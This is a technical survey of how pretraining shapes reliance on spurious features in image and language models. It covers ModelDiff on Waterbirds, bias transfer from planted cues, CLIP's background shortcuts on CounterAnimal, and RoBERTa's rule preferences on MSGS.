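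4. Use principal component analysis to find combinations of training images that recur in these remainders across many test images.
5. Look at the test images that match each combination best, guess what feature they share, and test the guess by adding that feature to other images.

Suppose the prediction for a yellow warbler depends on only two training images, one with yellow flowers in the background and one of another warbler. The datamodel is (0.8, 0.6) for the networks trained from scratch and (0, 1) for the pretrained ones. Removing the shared part, (0, 0.6), from the first datamodel leaves (0.8, 0). Only the image with the flowers still has a nonzero weight, so yellow is the feature to test.

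The subtraction also removes any cue that both kinds of network use in the same way, so ModelDiff is a poor measure of how much they both rely on water and land backgrounds.

The method can, however, find differences between networks that give the same answers, which makes it well suited to ambiguous data. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the test images that both kinds of network usually classified alike. For one of the two cues described below, they recovered almost the same combination of training images as before (a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical), and for the other a fairly similar one (0.74).

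### Yellow patches and human faces

ModelDiff picked out a group of test images of yellow landbirds, which suggested that networks trained from scratch treat yellow as evidence for "landbird". It also picked out a group of landbirds with people's faces in the background, which suggested that pretrained networks treat faces as evidence for the same class.

To test the first guess, Shah and colleagues added a yellow square to the test images. To test the second, they pasted faces from a collection of about 300 into the background, so that the faces didn't cover the bird. They averaged the change in confidence over all test images and 500 networks of each kind.

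| Measure | Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Change in "landbird" confidence, yellow square | −2 points | +9 points |
| Change in "landbird" confidence, human face | +3 points | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 89.1% | 63.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 63.9% | 5.7% |

The effects depend on the size of the patch. The paper also reports changes for the yellow square of +12 points from scratch and −4 with pretraining, and for faces of −1 from scratch and +4 with pretraining. Pretrained ResNet-18s responded to both patches much as the pretrained ResNet-50s did, so the pattern isn't limited to one network size.

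Pretraining replaced one unintended cue with another. The networks can't have learned to associate faces with landbirds from ImageNet, which has no "landbird" label. Shah and colleagues found that the pretrained networks' predictions on these test images depended strongly on Waterbirds training pictures with faces in the background. Most likely, faces happened to go with landbirds in the Waterbirds training set, and only the pretrained networks could recognise faces well enough to use this correlation. They could have learned to recognise faces from ImageNet because many of its photographs contain people, even though few of its categories are for people. Pretraining can therefore make both the bird and a spurious feature more salient.

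The 3-point shift in confidence is small, though, next to the 58-point rise in worst-group accuracy. Yellow is also a somewhat reasonable cue, since many landbirds are yellow and few seabirds are, but relying on it is a mistake when a yellow square or flower has the same effect as yellow plumage.

### What the accuracies say about the comparison

The paper's main text gives 63.9% as the average accuracy of the networks trained from scratch, but its appendix gives 63.6% and lists 63.9% as the worst-group accuracy of the pretrained networks. The main text's figure is almost certainly a copying error, though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

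More importantly, the networks trained from scratch were poor bird classifiers. About 78% of the birds in the Waterbirds validation set are landbirds, so if the test set has a similar mix, a classifier that always answers "landbird" gets about 78% right, well above their 63.6%. A classifier that only follows the background gets 50%, because the test backgrounds are balanced. The case study therefore compares a network that can recognise birds with one that mostly can't, so it's hard to know whether a network trained from scratch on far more bird pictures would still use yellow.

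The two kinds of network also had slightly different training settings, although the main text says the settings were the same. According to the appendix, the pretrained networks used a constant learning rate of 0.005, while the others started at 0.01 and cut the rate to a fifth of its value every 15 epochs. This could matter, because in another case study, on CIFAR-10, changing the learning rate and batch size altered how strongly networks associated a window-like pattern with trucks. But pretraining is a much more plausible cause of such large differences between the networks.

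Shah and colleagues also measured the average similarity between different networks' datamodels. ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet resembled ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet more than they resembled ResNet-50s trained from scratch or pretrained on synthetic images. The images used in pretraining, if any, affected how a network used the Waterbirds data more than the network's depth did.

### Planted cues that survive fine-tuning

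The face cue was present in the fine-tuning data, but a network can also keep a cue from pretraining that never appears there. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, which span 118 categories, and left the labels unchanged. They pretrained ResNet-18s on the modified dataset and then trained them on other tasks, such as CIFAR-10, whose images had no square.

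The researchers measured the cue's effect as the share of correctly classified test images that the network got wrong once the square was added. Because a square can cause mistakes just by covering something, they compared the result with networks pretrained on unmodified ImageNet. The planted cue increased errors on every target dataset they tried, though less when they fine-tuned the whole network than when they trained only the last layer. In further tests on CIFAR-10, every other architecture they tested was more resistant to the cue than ResNet-18 under full fine-tuning, so the size of that effect may not generalise.

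More planted squares made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to them. After transfer, the size of the effect was not clearly related to the number of squares, and even a small number produced an effect.

Salman and colleagues then put the square on target training images at random, so it carried no information about the label. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the model's reliance on the square, but training only the last layer did not. Some backbone features probably responded to both the square and useful properties of the image, and a new last layer couldn't separate the two.

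They got similar results with natural features:

- They pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats using pictures in which every dog appeared with a person and no cat did. After fine-tuning on 485 pictures of each animal without any people, the network was still highly sensitive to people.
- In faces from CelebA, they made age go with gender: 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then trained the network on 10,000 new faces in which age and gender were unrelated. It still relied on gender more than a network whose pretraining faces had been balanced, even with equal numbers of men and women and full fine-tuning.
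- Ordinary ImageNet pretraining, with nothing planted, left networks sensitive to round yellow shapes and to chain-link patterns. Pasting either onto CIFAR-10 images pushed their predictions towards particular categories, although CIFAR-10 contains neither tennis balls nor chain-link fences. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were barely affected.

So balancing the fine-tuning data removed the planted square but not the association between gender and age. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but they report that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss of accuracy. Both papers support the point that matters most for ambiguous data, that a pretrained preference can persist when nothing in the new data contradicts it.

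### Failed extrapolation and dataset bias

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that, as a rule of thumb, pretraining helps with poor extrapolation but not with dataset bias. A model *fails to extrapolate* if it does badly on inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as night-time photographs after training on daytime ones. It suffers from *dataset bias* if the test inputs are of a familiar kind but it learned a misleading pattern about them from the training data. For example, if 90% of the cats in the training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model has seen outdoor cats but may still call them dogs.

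They measure *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's accuracy on changed data exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary test data predicts. The prediction comes from models trained from scratch, whose two accuracies usually follow a regular trend. For example, if a model trained from scratch with 80% ordinary accuracy would be expected to get 60% on sketches, a pretrained model with the same ordinary accuracy and 65% on sketches has an effective robustness of 5 points. A pretrained model that improves on both kinds of data along the same trend has an effective robustness of zero.

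Cohen-Wang and colleagues first compared 78 ImageNet models trained from scratch with 55 that had been pretrained before training on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on sketches of the ImageNet categories. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that closely resemble the originals, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was only 1.8 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

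They then changed ImageNet in four ways to separate the two kinds of failure. They fine-tuned two pretrained versions of a vision transformer and compared them with the same architecture trained from scratch. One of the pretrained versions was CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

| Change between training and test | Kind of failure tested | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
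|---|---|---|
| In training, half the images have a tint specific to their category and half a random tint; at test, all tints are random | Dataset bias | Close to zero |
| Half the categories are rare in training (20% of images) and common at test (80%) | Dataset bias | Close to zero |
| Random tints appear only at test | Extrapolation | Substantial |
| Images are upside down only at test | Extrapolation | Substantial |

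Pretraining gave some effective robustness against the tint in only one case, when 90% of the training images had the tint of their category. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that randomly tinted images were then so rare that handling them was close to extrapolation, and that the pretrained models generalised better from the few examples.

One proposed remedy is to rely on pretraining for extrapolation and fine-tune on a small dataset with the bias removed. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so classifiers tend to miss blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole dataset had very little effective robustness. CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 pictures of women, half of them copies of the others with the hair colour edited, had high accuracy and much better effective robustness. Training from scratch on such pictures also made models more robust, but they needed many more pictures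 to reach comparable accuracy and transferred less well from women to men.

The amount of pretraining data may matter more for this kind of robustness than its content. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied features of the pretraining set, such as its categories and image diversity, and found that quantity was the main influence on effective robustness after fine-tuning. By contrast, Benoit and colleagues found that pretraining on the same images with and without labels led to very different worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds-CC.

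### Ambiguity as a problem of extrapolation

Even if pretraining can't fix dataset bias, it may still make a network rely on the bird rather than the background, because a complete correlation isn't dataset bias in the sense of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. If every waterbird in the training set is over water, a waterbird in a forest is a new kind of input, and classifying it requires extrapolation.

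Their theorem about logistic regression makes this exact. Suppose the training inputs lie in a subspace W of all possible inputs, and the training loss has a minimum. Gradient descent from the starting weights w_init then arrives at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init orthogonal to W)

where w* depends only on the training data. The reason is that each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so it can't change the weights in a direction that no training input has. Salman and colleagues use the same fact to explain how a planted cue can survive fine-tuning.

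When the correlation in the bird example is complete, W contains only inputs with b = g, and the direction orthogonal to W is the difference between the two weights. Pretraining therefore determines the model's answer for a mismatched bird, and fine-tuning does not change it.

The first two rows of the table apply the theorem to this case, with 5% of the labels wrong so that the loss has a minimum. In the last two rows, the background matches the label 95% of the time, and the network's bird feature is also imperfect, with independent errors. The final column gives the score for a waterbird on land whose bird feature is correct, so a positive score means the network classifies it correctly.

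| Training data | Starting weights (bird, background) | Final weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete correlation | (1, 0) | (1.97, 0.97) | +1.00 |
| Complete correlation | (0, 1) | (0.97, 1.97) | −1.00 |
| Exceptions; bird read correctly 90% of the time | Any | (2.20, 2.94) | −0.75 |
| Exceptions; bird read correctly 99% of the time | Any | (4.60, 2.94) | +1.65 |

The third row shows dataset bias. The background is the more reliable cue in the training data, so the best weights favour it, whatever the starting weights. The theorem takes the features as given, but pretraining a real network changes how well its backbone captures the bird. In the fourth row, better bird features make the bird the more reliable cue, so the same biased data lead to the right answer.

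This probably explains much of the rise in worst-group accuracy from 5.7% to 63.9% on ordinary Waterbirds, where the training set contains exceptions. The rise need not contradict the near-zero results on tinted images, because effective robustness excludes improvements that a model trained from scratch would also show at the same ordinary accuracy. The result with 90% tinted images suggests that the distinction also becomes less clear when exceptions are rare enough to memorise, because the network must still extrapolate to new ones.

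Pretraining does not always resolve ambiguity in favour of the intended feature. It settled the choice in the second row of the table as much as in the first, and the planted squares show that real networks can inherit an unwanted preference. Even on Waterbirds-CC, where ImageNet labels helped ordinary training in Benoit and colleagues' experiments, they only partly shifted the network towards using the bird.

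## CLIP and the shortcuts it brings from its training data

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures and their captions instead of category labels. It can classify new pictures by comparing them with written class names, so the task doesn't have to supply labels. Captions can be ambiguous, just as labels can. If most pictures captioned "polar bear" also show snow, snow helps to match the picture to its caption.

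### Training on pictures and captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The similarity s_ij between picture i and caption j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Training takes a large batch of pairs and adjusts both encoders so that each picture is more similar to its own caption than to any other in the batch. For picture i the loss is

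−log( exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) )

where τ is a small learned number that sets how much differences in similarity count. A matching term does the same for each caption. When Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, each batch had 33,600 pairs, so every picture had one right caption and 33,599 wrong ones.

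The model can lower this loss by using anything in a picture that helps match it to its caption. Scenery helps even when the caption doesn't mention it, because scenery narrows down which animals are likely.

### Where ambiguity enters

There are three common ways to classify pictures with CLIP, and ambiguity enters each differently.

*Zero-shot classification* uses no training on the task. The text encoder processes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model predicts the class whose phrase is most similar to the picture. Because the model never trains on the skewed labels of a dataset like Waterbirds, any reliance on backgrounds must come from pretraining. The model can also fail because it represents the class name poorly.

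A *linear probe* on CLIP's image encoder does use the task's labels. When those labels are ambiguous, the salience of each feature in CLIP's vectors affects which features the probe adopts.

*Fine-tuning* uses the labels too, and it can strengthen a weak bird feature in the encoder or make the background even more prominent.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyse why a class name alone doesn't solve the problem. They prove that a simplified CLIP with linear encoders misclassifies many mismatched pictures if the spurious feature is strong and closely correlated with the object in the pretraining data.

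A noise-free example shows the mechanism. With their simplified loss, training makes the similarity of a picture x and a text t proportional to x · C · t, where C is the covariance between picture features and caption features. Let the bird feature b and the background feature g be ±1 as before, but let the background be twice as strong in the picture, so that x = (b, 2g). Let r be the correlation between b and g in the pretraining pairs. A prompt that names only the waterbird then gives the picture a score of

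b + 4r · g

For a waterbird on land, the score is 1 − 4r. If r exceeds 0.25, the score is negative and the prediction is wrong. r exceeds 0.25 when the background matches the bird in more than 62.5% of the pretraining pictures. The prompt doesn't mention water, and the result is the same whether or not the captions mentioned it. If the background were only as strong as the bird, the score would be 1 − r, which is never negative.

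### CLIP on Waterbirds

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tried all three uses on Waterbirds. A zero-shot CLIP model with a ConvNeXt image encoder had an average accuracy of 75.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.2%. They also trained classifiers on two versions of the training set, one where 95% of the birds had matching backgrounds and one where all of them did. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) for the ConvNeXt and for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The last two rows are explained below.

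| Use of CLIP | ConvNeXt, 95% | ConvNeXt, 100% | ViT-B/16, 95% | ViT-B/16, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 47.2 | 47.2 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Linear probe | 57.1 | 31.3 | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.9 | 18.7 | 72.6 | 23.8 |
| Control on random backgrounds, then probe | 85.8 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 71.4 |
| Background-invariant pretraining, then probe | 92.5 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 |

Training on the bird labels helped when 5% of them broke the correlation, but hurt when none did. With complete correlation, the fine-tuned ConvNeXt's worst-group accuracy was 28.5 points lower than that of the same model without this training, and its average accuracy was 63.1% rather than 75.3%. If the fine-tuned model classified about 95% of the birds on matching backgrounds correctly, it got only about 30% of the mismatched ones right and so mostly followed the background.

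CLIP therefore had no advantage over ImageNet pretraining here. In Benoit and colleagues' experiments on completely correlated bird data, networks pretrained on ImageNet labels scored 30% to 33% on their worst group after ordinary training, though the training settings differed. The choice of CLIP's pretraining data also made little difference. Zaazou and Thomas fitted probes to four ViT-B/16 models pretrained on different collections, and all four scored 19% to 23% with complete correlation.

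CLIP does represent the birds well, since retraining the last layer on balanced pictures raised worst-group accuracy to 91.3% for both encoders. But the background seems to be more salient. When Zaazou and Thomas plotted CLIP's vectors in two dimensions, the pictures grouped first by background and only then by type of bird. A two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but this one is consistent with the probe results.

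Zero-shot scores on Waterbirds vary a lot between papers. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for CLIP with a larger transformer, ViT-L/14, and 72.9% for CLIP with a ResNet-50, so model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The wording of the class names is a plausible cause, since few web captions contain the word "landbird", but nobody has established it. A single zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence of how much CLIP relies on backgrounds. The comparison between 95% and 100% correlation is more informative, because the model and the test pictures stay the same.

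### Exceptions that don't disambiguate

Fine-tuning can also damage a good zero-shot classifier even when the correlation looks far from complete. Wang and colleagues put nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background colour assigned to that class, and the rest had one of ten other colours. Each test image had a colour assigned to a different class.

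CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored 69.7% zero-shot on pictures coloured like the training set and 68.3% on the test pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the first figure to 94.4% and cut the second to 5.3%. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss, on captions that named the object, gave 95.7% and 0.8%. Also naming the background colour in the captions didn't help. With a ViT-B/16, the best of the three kinds of fine-tuning reached only 21% on the test pictures.

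A fifth of the training pictures lack their class's colour, but the colours they have instead belong to no class, so a picture's colour never matches a wrong label. A network can therefore fit every training label by following the colour when it is one of the nine class colours and using the object otherwise. This would explain how the fine-tuned networks scored above 94% on ordinary pictures, where colour alone would give little more than 80%.

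### Teaching CLIP to ignore the background

The last row of the Waterbirds table comes from a method that changes CLIP before it sees the ambiguous labels. Zaazou and Thomas call it Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training. It has three steps:

1. Cut out a bird, paste it onto 10 random scenes, and average the vectors that CLIP's image encoder produces for them. The bird is the same in all 10 while the scenery varies, so the average, called an anchor, mostly represents the bird.
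2. Train the encoder so that the same bird on new random scenes gets a vector close to its anchor.
3. Freeze the encoder and fit a linear probe to the Waterbirds labels.

The method assumes that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of a foreground part and a background part. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas measured the cosine similarity between the vector for a composite picture and the sum of the vectors for its object and its background. The average was 0.82 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.72 for the same kind of transformer trained on ImageNet. CLIP's vectors for natural images all point in broadly similar directions, which raises the score for any combination of pictures, so part of the difference may not be due to additivity.

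Worst-group accuracy stayed above 91% even when the Waterbirds labels were completely correlated with the background, but much of the improvement came from the new composite pictures. In a control experiment, the encoder was trained on the same kind of composites with ordinary bird labels, then tested with the same probe. With complete correlation, this alone raised ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 71.4%, and the anchors added another 20 points.

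Someone has to decide that the bird, not the background, is the intended feature and then supply outlines of the birds, because the method doesn't find it in ambiguous data on its own. The outlines can be rough, and 50 birds were nearly enough if each appeared on enough backgrounds.

Retraining also cut the encoder's zero-shot accuracy on pictures of oceans from 81% to 1%, and on classrooms from 93% to 0%. Fine-tuning the retrained encoder on the skewed bird pictures made it rely on backgrounds again, so Zaazou and Thomas recommend keeping it frozen.

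### CounterAnimal

Waterbirds uses pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and its two class names are unusual for CLIP. Wang and colleagues' dataset, *CounterAnimal*, uses real photographs of animals with ordinary names. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi had earlier compared 42 models in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) by adding noise to different regions of ImageNet pictures. They found that zero-shot CLIP transformers were highly sensitive to spurious features, which suggested that a test like CounterAnimal was needed.

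Wang and colleagues started with animal names from ImageNet and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They removed unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass, water and sky. Then they tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 pretrained on the public collection LAION-400M, zero-shot with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal they kept, the photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background became the "hard" group.

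The resulting dataset had 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Averaged over all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones.

That 30-point drop overstates the problem, because the groups were chosen using that model's own mistakes. Other CLIP models with the same architecture dropped by 22 to 24 points. The first model itself dropped by only 23.5 points when Wang and colleagues averaged 80 phrasings of each class name instead of using one. Some shortcuts depend on the pretraining dataset. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on OpenAI's data recognised every polar bear on snow and 93.6% of those on grass.

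Larger models had smaller drops. Among models pretrained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the largest transformer. More data made much less difference, as the drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.9 points with LAION-400M and 20.0 with LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. Stricter filtering seemed to help. The drop for ViT-L/14 was 16.0 points with LAION-2B but only 9.4 with DataComp and 10.2 with DFN, two collections filtered for quality.

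### Comparison with ImageNet models

Networks trained on ImageNet labels also did worse on the hard photographs, but generally by less. An ImageNet ViT-B/16 dropped by 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture dropped by 14.4 to 20.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not always more robust, and that earlier comparisons favoured it because they used test sets designed around ImageNet models. One of those sets, ImageNet-A, consists of pictures chosen because they were difficult for ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s.

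The same criticism applies to CounterAnimal in reverse. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. On the new groups, that network dropped by 27.7 points and CLIP's ResNet-50 by 18.3. ImageNet models now generally had the larger drops, although the drops for CLIP and ImageNet versions of ViT-B/16 overlapped. The chosen backgrounds also changed, with the hard background for ostriches going from water to rock. CLIP and ImageNet models therefore have partly different shortcuts, and a test built from one family's mistakes makes that family look worse.

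Differences in overall accuracy also exaggerate the contrast. ImageNet models were trained on labels for exactly these animals, and more accurate models tend to have smaller drops. To reduce this effect, the table pairs models with almost the same accuracy on the easy photographs.

| ImageNet model | Easy | Hard | CLIP model and pretraining data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 | ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1 | 56.6 |
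| ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 | ResNet-50×64, OpenAI | 80.3 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 81.2 | 67.5 | ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 85.0 | 70.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3 | 79.9 |

The ImageNet model does better on the hard photographs in three pairs, by at most 4.4 points, and slightly worse in the other two. ImageNet models may still have a small advantage on average, as Wang and colleagues found when they fitted a trend to each family. But any advantage is much smaller than the difference in raw drops, and the photographs were selected to be difficult for CLIP.

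### Are the hard photographs simply harder?

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so they may differ in more than the background. Birds in trees might be smaller, partly hidden or in unusual poses. To test this, Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each picture, replaced everything outside the animal with grey, cropped the picture to the animal and ran CLIP again.

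For a ViT-L/14, the drop shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It should have disappeared if backgrounds caused all of it. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that backgrounds are a factor but may not be the main reason for the difference.

By this measure, backgrounds explain somewhat less than half of the drop, but the estimate is rough. Cropping also makes the animal larger, which could help more in the hard group if the animals there are smaller. Backgrounds would then matter even less than the 6.5 points suggest. The method also used the correct label to choose which outlined object to classify, although a version without the label gave nearly the same result (8.8 points). Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points with AlphaCLIP, a variant that receives the outline as an extra input. That result is less informative because AlphaCLIP still receives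 the background.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, estimate a much smaller effect. They grouped similar regions of each picture, prevented CLIP from using each group in turn, and measured how much the picture's similarity to the predicted class name fell. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the important regions lay mostly in the background. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes were background-driven. Background-driven mistakes therefore affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, which accounts for 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates.

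This probably underestimates the role of backgrounds, because about 60% of the mistakes were confusions between similar-looking animals. Suppose CLIP assigns almost equal probability to two species of snake, and grass in the background shifts its prediction to the wrong one. Most of the evidence for that prediction still comes from the snake, so the method would count the mistake as a foreground error even though a different background would have prevented it.

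Moving the same object to a new background is a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. Some classes lost almost nothing and others more than 50 points. The editing may have made some objects harder to recognise, so the new surroundings may not account for all of the fall.

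Backgrounds do affect CLIP, but CounterAnimal's raw drops are a poor measure of how much. The removal test suggests an effect of about 6 or 7 points for a ViT-L/14. ImageNet-trained transformers and ConvNeXts also dropped by 8 to 15 points on the same photographs. Some of that drop may come from reliance on backgrounds, but these models would also do worse if the hard photographs were harder for every model.

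### Has CLIP seen the test pictures?

CLIP does far better than ImageNet models on several other test sets, such as sketches of the ImageNet categories. One explanation is that its huge pretraining dataset contains similar sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch have near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near duplicates in its training data and 35% of those without any close match.

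To test whether such pictures explain CLIP's accuracy, they removed the pictures and retrained the model. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the sketch than that one. They measured similarity with CLIP's image vectors. They had also added ImageNet's training pictures to the collection, so afterwards the closest match to each sketch was no closer than it would be for a model trained on ImageNet.

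This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs would be expected to get only about 14%. Removing pictures similar to ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, reduced accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Accuracy hardly changed on the other four test sets.

Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. But this doesn't mean that CLIP can recognise sketches without having seen any. The retrained model still saw many sketches, just none too similar to the test pictures. It could have learned what sketches look like from drawings of cats and then applied this to drawings of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave open whether CLIP does this. They didn't try to remove all sketches, partly because it is unclear what should count as one.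 (Is a tattoo a sketch?)

They also did not test ambiguous data. A model can recognise sketches well and still associate polar bears with snow. Shortcuts probably depend more on how often an animal and a background appear together. Wang and colleagues retrieved the 100 LAION-5B pictures that best matched each animal's name and counted the backgrounds. For 36 of the 44 animals they list, the easy background was more common than the hard one. Polar bears appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass. The arctic fox was an exception, with 23 pictures on snow and 26 on grass, even though the CLIP model that defined the groups was 41 points less accurate on grass. The counts are only a rough guide to the training data, because searching for the best matches to a name may favour typical scenes.

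## RoBERTa on sentences with two possible rules

Pretraining CLIP on five times as many pictures barely changed how much accuracy it lost on the hard animal photographs. In language models, the amount of pretraining seems to matter more. The clearest measurements come from Warstadt and colleagues, who pretrained models on amounts of text ranging from 1 million to about 30 billion words and tested which of two rules each model learned from the same ambiguous sentences.

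Their models were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by predicting words masked out of ordinary text. To test them, Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"). It has 20 ambiguous tasks, each of which pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features:

- **Linguistic:** the sentence has an irregular past-tense verb; it has an adjective; its main verb is in the "-ing" form; or it uses the control construction, as in "Sue is eager to sleep" but not "Sue is likely to sleep". (Sue herself is eager, but what is likely is that she will sleep.)
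- **Surface:** the sentence begins with "the"; it contains "the"; "the" comes before "a"; it is longer than a set number of words; or it is in title case.

Here the linguistic feature is the core feature and the surface feature is the spurious one.

### One task in full

These eight sentences come from the task that pairs the main verb with the word "the".

| Purpose | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" |
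|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Exceptions | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | Yes | No |
| Exceptions | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | No | Yes |
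| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |
| Extra check | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. | Yes | Yes |
| Extra check | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. | No | No |

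The two features always agree in the training sentences and always disagree in the test sentences.

Every sentence has an "-ing" verb, so a model that follows the linguistic rule has to work out which verb is the main one rather than just look for those letters.

The test sentences also differ in grammatical structure, with the main verb last instead of first as in the training sentences shown here. A model that had learned "the first verb ends in -ing" would therefore get both test sentences wrong, as would a model that relied on "the". The extra check distinguishes these two models, because only the rule based on "the" gives the right answer there. MSGS also varies the order of clauses within the training set, which makes rules based on order harder to learn.

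### How the experiments work

A *control experiment* tests whether a model can learn a feature when no other feature competes with it. The nine control tasks, one per feature, have unambiguous labels. If a model did badly on a control, Warstadt and colleagues left out its results on every task that used that feature, since a model can't show a preference between two features if it only represents one.

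In an *ambiguous experiment*, the model is fine-tuned on about 10,000 sentences that fit both rules and then tested on sentences that fit only one. An *inoculation experiment* is the same except that exceptions, which fit only the linguistic rule, replace 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences (about 10, 30 or 100).

The *linguistic bias score* is the correlation between the model's predictions on the test sentences and the linguistic rule's labels. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule. If the two classes are the same size and the model follows the linguistic rule on a fraction *a* of each, the score is 2*a* − 1, so following the rule 75% of the time gives 0.5. A score of 0 is harder to interpret because a model can get it by mixing the rules or by guessing.

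Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 of their 13 models themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on each task with three learning rates, for a total of 3,471 runs.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

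Most models did almost perfectly on most of the control tasks, even after very little pretraining. The exceptions were adjectives and the syntactic control construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly.

The results on the ambiguous tasks were very different. The last column of the table below shows how many exceptions it took before RoBERTa began to favor the linguistic rule overall.

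| Words of pretraining | Preference with no exceptions | Exceptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | More than 1% for a complete switch |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Linguistic, though often surface | Already partway through the switch at 0% |

A model may need only a few million words of pretraining to represent a linguistic feature, but well over a billion before it tends to prefer that feature to a surface one. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) supports the first claim. It probed the same small RoBERTa models and found that about 10 million words produced 90% of the improvement in syntactic features.

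The preference also varied a lot between pairs of features. Most models ignored sentence length even without exceptions, but it was very hard to get models to stop using title case. When title case competed with irregular verbs, the models with 100 million and 1 billion words of pretraining needed 1% exceptions to reliably adopt the verb rule, whereas RoBERTa-base needed only 0.1%.

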